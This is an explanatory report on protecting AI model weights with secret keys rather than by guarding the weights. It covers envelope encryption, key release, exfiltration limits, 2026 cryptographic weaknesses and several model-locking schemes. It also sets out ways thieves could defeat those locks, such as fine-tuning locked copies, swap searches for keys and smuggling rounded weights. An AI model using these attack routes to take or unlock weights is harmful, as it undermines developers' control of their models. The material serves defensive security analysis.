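# Controlling an AI model through a private key compared with controlling its weights

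## What it would mean for a key to be as good as the weights

A modern AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, its weights. The program is short and often public. The weights are expensive to produce, because training starts from random numbers and adjusts them over a vast quantity of text or images until the program's outputs are good. A developer that wants to keep control of a model therefore usually keeps the weights on its own machines and lets nobody copy them. Alternatively, it can distribute the weights, or accept that they may leak, and make them useless to anyone who lacks a short secret, the key. A key is appealing largely because it is small. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, while a 256-bit key fits in 32 bytes. A developer can keep the key inside a chip, split it among several people, or destroy it in an instant.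 Whether guarding the key protects the model as well as guarding the weights depends on how the key works and who is attacking.

Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights. Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, a = g(W·x), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the unit's weights and g the function. Ordinary hardware can do this sum only if W is present in readable form. (Cryptographers do have a way to compute on numbers that stay encrypted, called homomorphic encryption, at a heavy cost in speed.)

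Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, adjusting its weights to reduce the error in its outputs. It takes a small fraction of the data and computing power of the original training. A stolen model is therefore worth having even if it does not yet do what the thief wants, and fine-tuning may soon remove safeguards that the developer trained into the weights. Someone with only query access, who can send inputs to a model running elsewhere and see its outputs, cannot fine-tune it directly.

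Encryption can be symmetric or public-key, and strictly speaking only public-key encryption has a "private key". Symmetric encryption, such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key encryption, the owner generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A developer sending weights to a customer would normally combine the two methods, encrypting the weights with a symmetric key, which is fast for large files, and then encrypting that key with the customer's public key. Most proposals for "controlling a model through a private key" concern a symmetric key, and "private" just means that someone keeps it secret.

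### Encrypting, locking and controlling access

"Protecting a model with a key" can mean three different arrangements. One is ordinary encryption of the weights, which makes the stored file unreadable without the key. Anyone who decrypts the file has the entire original model.

Locking a model, unlike encrypting it, leaves the stored numbers readable. Anyone can load and run them, but the model performs badly, or lacks some abilities, unless the computation uses the key. In one early example, the developers trained an image classifier on pictures whose pixels they had shuffled in a secret order, which served as the key. The classifier named about 94% of test images correctly with the right shuffle and about 20% with a wrong one. The file contains the actual trained weights, but they work well only on images shuffled with the key.

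The last arrangement controls who may query a service. The developer keeps the weights private and issues credentials for an API, the interface through which other programs send requests. An "API key" gives access to an account and has no mathematical connection with the weights, so it offers no protection once someone else has a copy of them. The phrase "model access controls" is also ambiguous. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* distinguishes limits on API access, limits on who may deploy a model commercially, and limits on the release of weights. Releasing weights is harder to reverse than granting API access or allowing commercial deployment, because many of the safety measures available after deployment disappear once the weights are public.

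### The exchange on the EA Forum

A short exchange on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, set out the case for locking models with a secret key and the main objection to it. On 23 April 2023, some weeks after the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online, Madhav Malhotra posted *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey of four methods that make a model's accuracy depend on such a key. Malhotra granted that models were usually kept behind an API, and that this was desirable, but he saw gaps in this protection that made defences inside the weights worth exploring. Developers may add an API only after training, when they should have thought about security earlier. A self-driving car cannot wait for a reply over the network. An API also offers no protection once the weights have leaked.

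In a comment under the post, Onni Aarne said he could not see who the locks were meant to stop. Running a model on an untrusted user's device requires both the usable weights and the key to be in the device's memory at some point, and by default the user can read them there. Aarne asked what the methods add to the simpler policy of "just encrypt the weights when not in use". A lock also would not stop authorised users from misusing the model without modifying it, since they already have access to the working model.

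Decrypting a model in memory before using it is ordinary practice. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models on devices, accepts encrypted models, but according to its documentation, programmers should decrypt them into a temporary block of memory before loading them. In the sample code, the user supplies the password. This kind of encryption protects the model while it is stored on disk, but not once it is loaded for use.

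Malhotra conceded in reply that the research papers were vague about how to keep the keys safe, and that one of the four methods amounted to encrypting the weights when not in use. Another altered only the few dozen weights that most influence the output, to save the time of decrypting them all. The other two, the pixel shuffle and a scheme that flips signs inside the network according to a key held in special chips, are supposed to make the weights useless without the key even while the model is running. Malhotra wanted such locks as an extra layer behind an API or trusted hardware, so that a breach of the server would do less damage. They would not stop a state or a large company, but they might stop a rogue group of hackers. Governments would then have fewer parties to regulate, and those parties would have more predictable incentives.

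Aarne's argument is stronger wherever one person controls the whole device, because a lock whose key sits in the same memory as the weights only delays that person until they find the key. But Malhotra's reply identifies a case that encryption at rest doesn't cover. A busy service keeps its weights decrypted in memory all day, so an intruder who copies the memory gets a working model. With a lock on the inputs, the machine that holds the weights never needs the key, because the customer's own device can shuffle the inputs before sending them. The same intruder then gets only a locked copy. The value of this protection depends entirely on how hard the copy is to unlock.

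The argument about weaker attackers is less convincing, because it assumes that each attacker has to break the lock alone. If one capable group unlocks the model and posts the result, everyone can use it, including hackers who could never have unlocked it themselves. A lock that stops only amateurs will delay them for some time, and it will protect models that no skilled attacker cares to publish.

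Aarne also suggested running the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the machine's operating system is not supposed to be able to read, though Aarne would not rely on this against nation states. Aarne also warned that a user might train an equivalent model on the protected model's answers, in which case encrypting the weights achieves little. Malhotra agreed that existing locks could not prevent such copying, and favoured trusted hardware wherever the application allows it. One could also combine methods, for instance by encrypting old snapshots from training and running only the newest version on trusted hardware.

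### Three attackers

Much of the disagreement comes from leaving the attacker unspecified. It helps to sort attackers by what they hold.

The attacker here is a thief who has the model's files but not the key. They may have broken into a server, bribed an employee or downloaded a leak, and they can load, run and fine-tune whatever the files contain on their own machines for as long as they like. If they also had the key, no key-based method would offer any protection.

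An operator has the machine, lawful use of the key, or both. This may be a cloud company, a customer who runs the model on their own premises, or a member of the developer's staff. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* names three parties to a typical AI computation: the owner of the model, the end user who supplies the data, and the service provider. The operator is usually the service provider. An operator doesn't need to break in, because the model has to work for them. The developer fears that the operator will read out the weights, remove the safeguards, or use a properly unlocked model in a way the developer never permitted.

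A querier has only outputs. In Anthropic's scheme this is the end user, who may be a paying customer in good standing.

Security engineers make a related distinction between data at rest, in transit and in use, as in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit, which is where a thief most often finds a file. Operators are hard to stop because they have access to the weights in use, which ordinary encryption does not protect.

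### A test of equivalence

"As good as" needs a measure. Let P(S, B) be the best performance that an attacker can reach with access S to the model and a budget B of data and computing power. Performance here means the score on whatever the developer wants to withhold, which could be general ability or a single dangerous skill. For a thief, S might be nothing at all, a locked copy, or the plaintext weights. "Nothing" means nothing of this developer's. The attacker can still train a model from scratch, or start from one that somebody else has published. For any given budget,

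P(nothing, B) ≤ P(locked copy, B) ≤ P(plaintext weights, B).

The left-hand inequality holds because a thief can always delete the file. The right-hand inequality holds approximately, because a thief with the plaintext weights could lock a copy themselves if that helped.

A developer that guards its weights perfectly leaves the thief with nothing. So a key is as good as the weights, against theft, if

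P(locked copy, B) ≈ P(nothing, B)

for every budget that a realistic thief could afford. The difference between the two sides is the gain from the locked copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90 on some test, and 20 when locked. A thief with a modest budget fine-tunes the locked copy up to 85. The same budget without the copy would have produced a model that scores 40. The plaintext weights would have been worth 50 points to this thief and the locked copy is worth 45, so the lock has protected very little, for all that the score of 20 looked reassuring.

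How much a thief gains from copying a locked model depends on the thief's budget. A thief with no budget can only run the model as it is, and gets poor answers. A thief who can afford to train an equally good model from scratch has no use for the copy. The danger comes from thieves who can afford to repair the locked model but not to build their own. Published results are easy to misread because designers of locks tend to lead with the model's accuracy under a wrong key, which describes only the thief with no budget.

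Sound encryption passes the test because no feasible computation can tell its ciphertext apart from random bits. If an attack could use encrypted weights, without the key, to build a better model than the same budget would otherwise allow, anyone could run that attack on an unknown string of bits and use the resulting model's score to tell whether the string was ciphertext or noise. A sound cipher rules this out. Encrypted weights are therefore no more useful to a thief than a file of random numbers of the same length, except that the length reveals the model's approximate size. Guessing a 256-bit key is also hopeless, because a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

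Nobody has proved that AES has this property. Confidence in it rests on decades of failed public attacks and applies to any file, whatever its contents. The protection also depends on the key staying secret, because a thief who gets the key moves at once from P(nothing, B) to P(plaintext weights, B).

No such argument covers a lock. The stored numbers are readable and still contain much of what training put there, and no general theorem ties the work of repairing them to a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The gain from a locked copy therefore has to be found by experiment for each lock and model, measuring a thief's results both with the copy and without it. Malhotra's survey shows why both measurements are necessary. The designers of the sign-flipping lock reported that training from random weights did better than fine-tuning the locked copy, even though fine-tuning easily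 restored high accuracy with a small fraction of the original data. If so, the thief gained nothing from the file. However, the models were small image classifiers, which take little compute to train from scratch. For a large language model, P(nothing, B) is far lower at any budget an ordinary thief has, and the same lock could easily fail.

Experiments can also underestimate what an attacker could do with a locked copy, because P stands for the best attack and researchers can only try the attacks they think of. A large gain from having the copy is good evidence that the lock is weak, provided researchers also made a serious attempt without the copy, but a small gain may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to fine-tune. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is similarly cautious in defining a dual-use foundation model, a general model with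 seriously dangerous abilities. Its definition includes such models even if they are released with technical safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities.

If the developer had kept the weights, an operator could only have queried the model on the developer's terms, like any customer of the developer's own service. Against an operator, a key is as good as the weights if possessing the machine and lawfully using the key allow no more than that. The operator should be unable to extract the plaintext weights, fine-tune them, switch off the developer's filters or keep running the model after permission ends. Encryption at rest fails this test because decrypting the file gives the operator the complete plaintext weights. If the operator is one of the developer's own employees, the comparison is with what that employee could do if the weights were under guard and no key existed.

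Guarding a key and guarding the weights protect equally well against people who can only query the model, because the service gives the same answers either way. Under both arrangements, a competitor can train a new model on those answers, a technique known as distillation. If the answers plus a given budget yield a much better model than the budget alone, the competitor can gain much of the original model's ability without obtaining the weights file or the key.

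## Encrypting stored weights and guarding the key

The oldest key-based protection is to encrypt the weights when they are not in use. The ciphertext alone is useless to a thief, so the weak points are the handling of the key and the times when the file is decrypted.

Cloud companies generally protect large files with two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. When a training run finishes, software on the developer's machines generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, and uses it to encrypt the weights with the AES-256 cipher. Modern processors have circuits for AES, so encrypting even a very large file takes only minutes. The usual mode, GCM, also computes a short tag that makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the data. A single pass of GCM can cover just under 69 gigabytes, so the software splits larger files into pieces.

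The developer then has to keep the data key somewhere, and keeping it beside the file would defeat the purpose. The software therefore sends it to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never hands it out. The module encrypts the data key under the master key (engineers call this wrapping) and returns the result. If W is the weights, k the data key and m the master key, the developer stores

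C = E_k(W) and c = E_m(k)

side by side and erases k. Someone who copies both files still needs m, which exists only in the module and its backups.

A server that needs the model sends the wrapped key and its own credentials to a key-release service, the software that handles requests to the module. The service checks whether the server is allowed to have the key, may wait for a person to approve, and logs the request. It then has the module unwrap the data key and sends that key to the server over an encrypted connection. The server decrypts the weights into its memory. The developer can deny a server the key at any time by changing the service's rules, without changing the weights, but a server that has already loaded the model keeps its decrypted copy.

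The encryption in both formulas is normally symmetric. Public-key cryptography is used when a data key travels to another organisation or over an encrypted connection, whose two ends use it to agree on a temporary key. Digital signatures, which are also public-key, are used to verify the identity of the servers and the module's internal software.

### Where the plaintext comes back

Weights are in plaintext in the chips' memory during training and whenever a server loads them. Other plaintext copies are easier to forget. Engineers decrypt the file to convert the weights to more compact formats, fine-tune them or test them, and each of these jobs may leave a temporary copy on a disk. When a server crashes, its operating system may save the contents of memory to a diagnostic file. Anyone who steals the weights from one of these places has the model, however well the developer protects the key.

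The module also protects the master key only against copying, not against use. An intruder who takes over a server with permission to load the model can request the data key as the server would, and the log will show an ordinary request. The security of the weights therefore depends heavily on the rules for who may request the key. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, includes a strict access rule. Any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical device, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This rule makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights.

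Anthropic designed these measures to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not against "sophisticated" insiders or states that target the company specifically. The company defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and a key-release service gives keys to these same people.

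Because encryption leaves so many openings, security catalogues treat it as one layer among several. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, protecting them cryptographically while systems generate and store them, and using hardware-based encryption for stored copies. Its full table lists 19 controls on model weights, most of which concern guarding the weights themselves. Under these controls, developers should restrict access by role, keep weights on secure servers instead of local devices, isolate that storage from outside networks, and separate the systems that process weights from the rest. They should also control entry to the building with badges, guards and surveillance, back up the weights, keep an inventory of models in use, patch their systems, and use hashes and signatures to check the files for tampering.

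Five of the 19 controls call for encryption, but none covers storing, replacing or destroying the keys. In its full table, RAND justifies encrypting weights at rest and in transit by claiming that this "ensures" nobody can extract the model without authorisation. In its shorter list, RAND claims only that encryption makes unauthorised extraction less likely. The weaker claim is right, because the weights are decrypted so often.

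### A terabyte and 32 bytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder who can send 10 megabytes per second out of the developer's network without attracting attention would need about 28 hours to copy it. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take eleven and a half days. Copying a 256-bit key at the faster rate would take about three millionths of a second. The key can also be written as 64 digits and letters, which fit in one text message or on a slip of paper.

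Because model weights are so large, developers can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves their networks. In its 2025 account, Anthropic reported "preliminary" limits of this kind on the computing environments that hold its weights. It called the limits experimental, unlike most of its other controls, and did not publish the rate. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an intruder who had badly compromised its other systems would find it very hard to copy the weights out before being noticed. Setting up the limits had already forced the company to learn what data was leaving its network and why. It also saw them as preparation for the possibility that weights might one day have to be kept on networks with no outside connection.

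Tight limits are feasible because a language model's legitimate output is small. A service that sent out a million English words every second would need only about 6 megabytes per second for the text. But a thief can round each weight to half a byte, which halves the file and cuts the 28 hours to 14, usually with a small loss of quality. A thief can also send pieces in parallel over several routes out of the network. Network limits don't stop a thief who walks out with a disk.

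No limit of this kind can stop a key from getting out, because any connection that carries useful traffic can carry 32 bytes. Encrypting the weights still doesn't make them easier to steal, since a thief who has only the key has nothing to decrypt. The ciphertext is as large as the weights, and good ciphertext cannot be compressed or rounded off. While the ciphertext stays inside the network, the thief has to steal the key and then either spend 28 hours getting the file out or decrypt it inside and smuggle out a rounded copy.

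The size of the weights no longer protects them once someone else has the encrypted file. The developer may have shipped copies to customers or left a backup with a cloud company, or a thief may have taken the file in an earlier break-in. Stealing the model then only requires sending out the key, which fits in one short message. A developer that publishes encrypted weights can't use traffic limits to prevent theft, so it must be able to guard a 32-byte key much better than it could have guarded a terabyte of weights.

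A key can be easier to guard than the weights in some respects. The weights have to sit in ordinary storage and be spread across many chips when the model runs, while a master key can stay inside a single hardware security module that erases it if anyone opens the case. The developer can also split the master key among several people, so that nobody can use it alone. The data key, which decrypts the weights, is harder to protect. It leaves the module every time a server loads the model, and it stays in that server's memory, where the module can't protect it, until the software erases it.

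### Replacing and destroying keys

Replacing a master key takes little work. The module unwraps each data key with the old master key and wraps it again with the new one, which changes a few dozen bytes per file. Many services skip this step and keep the old master key to open old files, while using the new one for new files. Replacing the data key takes more work because the developer has to decrypt the whole terabyte and encrypt it again, but this is still routine.

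Neither kind of replacement protects ciphertext that somebody has already copied. If a thief copied C and c last year, last year's master key still unlocks them. Changing a password shuts out a thief because a server checks the password at every login, but no server checks anything when a thief decrypts a file on their own computer. Replacement protects the versions of the model that the developer encrypts afterwards, and it limits how many files a single leaked key can open. If a data key has leaked and someone may have copied the ciphertext, the developer should treat the weights encrypted under that key as lost.

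If the developer erases every copy of the master key and no copy of the data key survives, nobody can decrypt any copy of C, even one on a forgotten backup tape or a thief's disk. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and it amounts to deleting every encrypted copy of the weights. By the test of equivalence, a thief who holds the ciphertext then stays at P(nothing, B) until someone breaks the cipher. A developer has no comparable remedy for leaked plaintext weights, so in this one respect a key gives more control than guarding the weights does.

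Erasing a key makes the encrypted weights unrecoverable only if every copy of the key is erased. A developer that loses its only key also loses a model that may have been very expensive to train, so it will keep spare copies, perhaps in a second module in another city. Each spare reduces the risk of accidental loss but makes it harder to be sure that every copy has been destroyed. Erasing keys also leaves behind any plaintext weights on running servers or in temporary files. It is harder still to convince an outsider, such as a regulator who ordered the deletion, that the model is gone. The regulator can watch a module erase its key but cannot see a copy that someone made the year before.

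### Stealing now and decrypting later

A thief who has ciphertext but no key can keep the ciphertext, since storing a terabyte costs very little. The thief could decrypt it later if the developer misplaces a key, an employee sells one, or somebody breaks an algorithm that keeps the key secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

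How long encryption needs to hold depends on how long the secret keeps its value. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas most people would not mind if somebody read their shopping history in 75 years. Model weights lose their value fairly quickly. A thief who decrypts them gains the difference between P(plaintext weights, B) and P(nothing, B), and the second quantity rises as published models improve and training becomes cheaper. A thief who gets the key next month gains almost everything, but in ten years better models may be free to download. The encryption on a typical model therefore has to hold for years rather than most of a century. An exception would be a model with a dangerous skill learned from secret data, which nobody else is likely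 to reproduce.

### How secure the cryptography is now

AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in the algorithms used to protect their own weights. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two new attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One concerned AES, the symmetric cipher used to encrypt the weights file and to wrap the data key under the master key.

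AES scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds, ten for a 128-bit key and fourteen for a 256-bit key, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The new result sped up a known line of attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The attack does not work on full AES, and AES-256 has twice as many rounds as the version attacked. The other attack significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate digital signature method. Signature methods do not encrypt data, so breaking HAWK could not have directly exposed a data key. Anthropic said that neither result affected any system in production.

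A developer might use RSA, the oldest widely used public-key method, to wrap a data key for a customer. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and longer numbers are harder to factor. By the usual estimates, 1,024-bit RSA is about as hard to break as a symmetric cipher with an 80-bit key, and 3,072-bit RSA matches a 128-bit key. US standards ruled out 1,024-bit RSA for wrapping keys more than a decade ago. If a developer still used it to protect a 256-bit AES key, an attacker would target the much weaker RSA encryption instead of AES.

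The most serious news came on 2 December 2026, when the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's bugs will not remove them. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, the public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and they are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattice cryptography. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

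Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. In its advisory, the NSA asked operators to look for several public-key methods it does not approve. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that certain widely used elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods, are probably broken or much weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives and the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the guidance itself contains no statement that the listed algorithms are broken. Their caution and Hurst's are justified, because the list is weak evidence about a discovery that the people who know of it may not discuss.

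The official advice is clearer than the findings. After assessing Anthropic's reported research, the standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them much faster, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that NIST also plans to retire older standards sooner, and worries that a rushed change could itself take important systems down. According to a report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, British officials likewise confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". An executive order of June 2026 had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years over their own migration, but now intend to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems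 earlier.

Post-quantum standards replace public-key algorithms but leave AES in place, so a developer need not re-encrypt its stored weights with a different cipher. The change affects how data keys are sent and how machines prove their identity. If a thief has copied the encrypted weights and recorded the connection over which a server fetched the data key, the weights could still be exposed later. Once the public-key method that set up that connection is broken, the thief can decrypt the recording, read the 32-byte data key and decrypt the whole file, even if AES has no weakness.

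An attacker who breaks a signature method can forge approvals from then on, though the break does not reveal anything recorded in the past. By forging a signature on a security module's internal software, the attacker might be able to make the module install a version that reveals its master key. The NSA warned that the signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. This warning applies to security modules and to the processors whose signed reports, or attestations, a developer may require before releasing a key.

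A developer can reduce this exposure a good deal. It can wrap stored keys with symmetric encryption inside its own modules, and set up its connections with a hybrid method, which combines an old public-key algorithm with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. Valsorda noted that the NSA now accepts hybrids after long recommending against them, and took this as a sign of haste. Where a system cannot change yet, the agency's guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Connections that someone recorded before the developer made these changes remain exposed, and a new data key will not help if the thief already has the old ciphertext.

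## Models altered so that they need a key

A lock is meant to protect a model even when someone copies the weights from a running server's memory. The developer can build the key into the inputs, the signals inside the network or the weights.

Researchers tested the early locks on small image classifiers, mostly using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, so a working lock should reduce the model's accuracy without the key to about that level.

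### Shuffled pixels

Pyone and colleagues proposed the pixel-shuffling lock in 2020, and MaungMaung and Kiva (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, extended and tested it. The developer cuts every picture into square blocks and writes the numbers in each block as a list. The key α is a reordering of that list, and the shuffled block x′ is given by

x′(α_k) = x(k),

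where x(k) is the k-th number in the original block. In a 2 by 2 block of a colour picture, each of the four pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 12 numbers. If the key begins 7, 2, 11, the first number moves to seventh place, the second stays where it is and the third moves to eleventh place. The same reordering applies to all 256 blocks of a CIFAR-10 picture, which measures 32 by 32 pixels.

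Twelve numbers can be reordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, or about 2^29. An attacker who can test a thousand keys a second, each on a handful of labelled pictures, can try them all in five and a half days. A 4 by 4 block has 48 numbers and so 48!, or about 2^203, possible keys, which is far too many to try.

With 4 by 4 blocks, MaungMaung and Kiya's locked network scored 92.6% on CIFAR-10 with the right key, against 95.5% for an ordinary network. It averaged 20.2% over 1,000 wrong keys and scored 27.8% on unshuffled images. Larger blocks protect the network better but make it less accurate even with the right key. With 16 by 16 blocks, accuracy fell to 10.6% with wrong keys and 77.2% with the right one.

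Small blocks disturb only the fine detail of a picture, so the lock gets weaker as pictures get larger. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the model with the 2 by 2 lock classified 73.0% of pictures correctly with the right key and 46.6% with wrong ones. Even with the 4 by 4 lock, the model classified 33.0% of unshuffled pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

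### Why a huge number of keys is not enough

With a sound cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit produces noise, as a random key does. An attacker cannot tell when a guess is close, so the only way to find the key is to try them all. The lock with 2^203 keys lacks this protection. When MaungMaung and Kiya swapped two of the 48 entries in the correct key for 4 by 4 blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.8 percentage points on average. An attacker can therefore tell from the model's accuracy when a guess is close.

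They also tried an attack that exploits this. It starts from a random key, swaps each of the 1,128 possible pairs of entries in turn, and keeps each swap that improves accuracy on some labelled pictures. Against pixel shuffling, it reached only 25.7% accuracy. But the same search nearly broke another of their locks, which encrypts the numbers at secret positions in each block and leaves the others alone. That lock has 2^48 (about 280 trillion) possible keys, yet after trying 1,128 swaps the attacker had a key that gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the right key. The poor result against shuffling is also weak evidence of safety, because the search makes a single pass and uses only the accuracy score. An attacker who has the weights can do better. Shuffling a block is the same as multiplying its 48 numbers by a 48 by 48 table of zeros and ones, so the attacker could put an adjustable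 table in front of the locked network and train its 2,304 entries like any other weights.

An attacker who fine-tunes the locked network does not need to find the key, so the number of possible keys does not matter. MaungMaung and Kiya tested this attack by choosing a new key and continuing to train the locked network with it on a small set of pictures. Accuracy reached 46.7% with 1,000 pictures and 86.3% with 10,000, a fifth of the training set. They took this as a sign of robustness, since the right key gives 92.6%. But they did not train a network from random weights on the same 10,000 pictures, so it is unknown how much the locked network helped the attacker.

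Another of their experiments had the same problem. They took a locked network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and retrained it to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 83.5% accuracy, while an unlocked network retrained in the same way reached 90.6%, so the lock did make the stolen network less useful for a new task. However, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 from the start reached 95.5%, so a thief with that much data had little reason to steal either network.

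### Early locks on the weights

Chakraborty and colleagues' sign-flipping lock of 2020, which Malhotra's survey covered, acts on the signals inside the network. Each protected unit j has a key bit k_j, and its output is

a_j = g((−1)^(k_j) · Σ_i w_ij x_i),

where the x_i are the incoming numbers, the w_ij the unit's weights and g its fixed function. If the bit is 0, the unit works as usual. If it is 1, the sum changes sign before it goes through g. The developer trains the network with the flips in place. A thief who runs the weights without the special chips that hold the key gets the wrong sign at every unit whose bit is 1.

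Fine-tuning repairs most of this damage. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) reports that a thief with 10% of the training data could raise a sign-flipped network's accuracy to 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Training from random weights did even better, so these figures also roughly show what a thief can achieve with a tenth of the data and no stolen file.

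Alam and Mukhopadhyay's own lock scrambles every weight. Starting from one master key, it uses the key schedule of AES, the procedure by which that cipher expands a short key into longer material, to derive a separate key k_i for each weight w_i. The stored weight is

w_i′ = S[w_i ⊕ k_i],

where ⊕ flips the bits of w_i wherever k_i has a 1, and S is the S-box, a fixed table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. To run the model, the program looks up each stored weight in the reverse table, applies k_i again and gets w_i back. It does this for every query, so the unlocked weights need not stay in memory between queries. With the right key the models were as accurate as before, and with 100 random wrong keys they did no better than guessing on average.

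This scheme is much closer to encryption than to the other locks, but the encryption is weak. The S-box is public, so a thief can reverse it and obtain w_i ⊕ k_i for every weight, which leaves only the keys k_i to keep the weights secret. The ordinary AES schedule for a 128-bit key produces only 176 bytes, while the largest model tested has 1.25 million weights, and Alam and Mukhopadhyay do not explain how they extended the schedule to cover them. If the key bytes repeat, the thief can exploit the predictable pattern of trained weights, most of which are close to zero. Using AES in the normal way would avoid this problem, but the machine would have to decrypt the weights for each query, and an operator watching the memory during a query would still see them.

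In their fine-tuning test, a thief with 10% of the training data could not raise the scrambled model above guessing on any of three collections. One was MNIST, a very easy collection with 60,000 handwritten digits for training. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) trained a small network from random weights on 5,000 of these digits, fewer than the thief had, and the network named 96.9% of new digits correctly. Scrambled weights are therefore a much worse starting point than random ones, and a thief would do better to train a new model. The locked copy gave the thief no advantage under this attack, as it should in any scheme resembling encryption, but this result is only weak evidence of how hard the key is to recover.

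Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, went to the other extreme and changed as few weights as possible. Their program calculates how strongly each weight in a layer affects the model's error L on 300 sample pictures, and picks the weight w with the strongest effect. It then adds

η = θ · sign(∂L/∂w) · (max W − min W),

where the sign makes the error go up, W stands for all the weights in that layer and θ is a small constant, 0.07 in their tests. In a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, each step moves one weight by 0.07. The program repeats this until the error passes a chosen limit, while keeping the altered weights within the layer's normal range so that they do not stand out. The key is the list of altered positions and the amounts added.

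Xue and colleagues cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 10.9% by changing 47 of its 850,864 weights. Changing 48 of 23 million weights in a network that recognises traffic signs cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 6.9%. But someone who steals either network still gets more than 99.99% of the original weights. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 43.8%. An attacker who knew the method, and so looked for influential weights and tried to undo the likely changes, reached 62.0% without any key. Xue and colleagues counted both results as evidence of robustness because accuracy remained well below 92.0%. The results would still encourage a thief, because a first attempt at reversing a few dozen changes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

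### Keeping the lock when the model changes

Developers update their models often, and an update can undo a lock by accident. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, used AdvParams to lock a network trained on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The network then scored 91.8% without the key, against 94.3% for an authorised user. With two similar locks, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, the scores without the key were 93.4% and 80.1%. After each such update, the developer would have to lock the model again and send out a new copy.

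Their own design, ADALOC, avoids this by making the key a part of the model. The program ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and takes the top 5%. If S is the set of positions of the weights in those units, the key is the list of their values, and the locked file has a zero at every position in S. To adapt the model to new data, the developer solves

minimise the average error over θ, with θ_j = θ_j* for every j outside S,

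where θ* are the weights before the update. Only the key weights may change, so the published 95% stays the same for every version, and customers need only a new key.

Accuracy depends heavily on choosing the largest units. Networks adapted to CIFAR-100 in this way reached 81% to 90%, about the same as when every weight could change. When Wang and colleagues allowed a random 5% to change instead, one network's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 28.6%. In their main comparison, the updated CIFAR-10 network scored 91.3% with the key and 10.0% without it. A language model that sorts news stories into four subjects scored 87.2% with the key and 25.3% without it. Both scores without the key are about what guessing would give.

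They support the lock with a theorem. If the key holds a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers, removing it multiplies a bound on the variance of the network's output by at most (1 − α)^L, which is about 0.08 for α = 0.05 and 50 layers. But a classifier picks the class with the highest output, and shrinking all the outputs by the same factor doesn't change which one is highest. The theorem therefore cannot show that a locked network is useless, and the evidence for that comes from the measurements.

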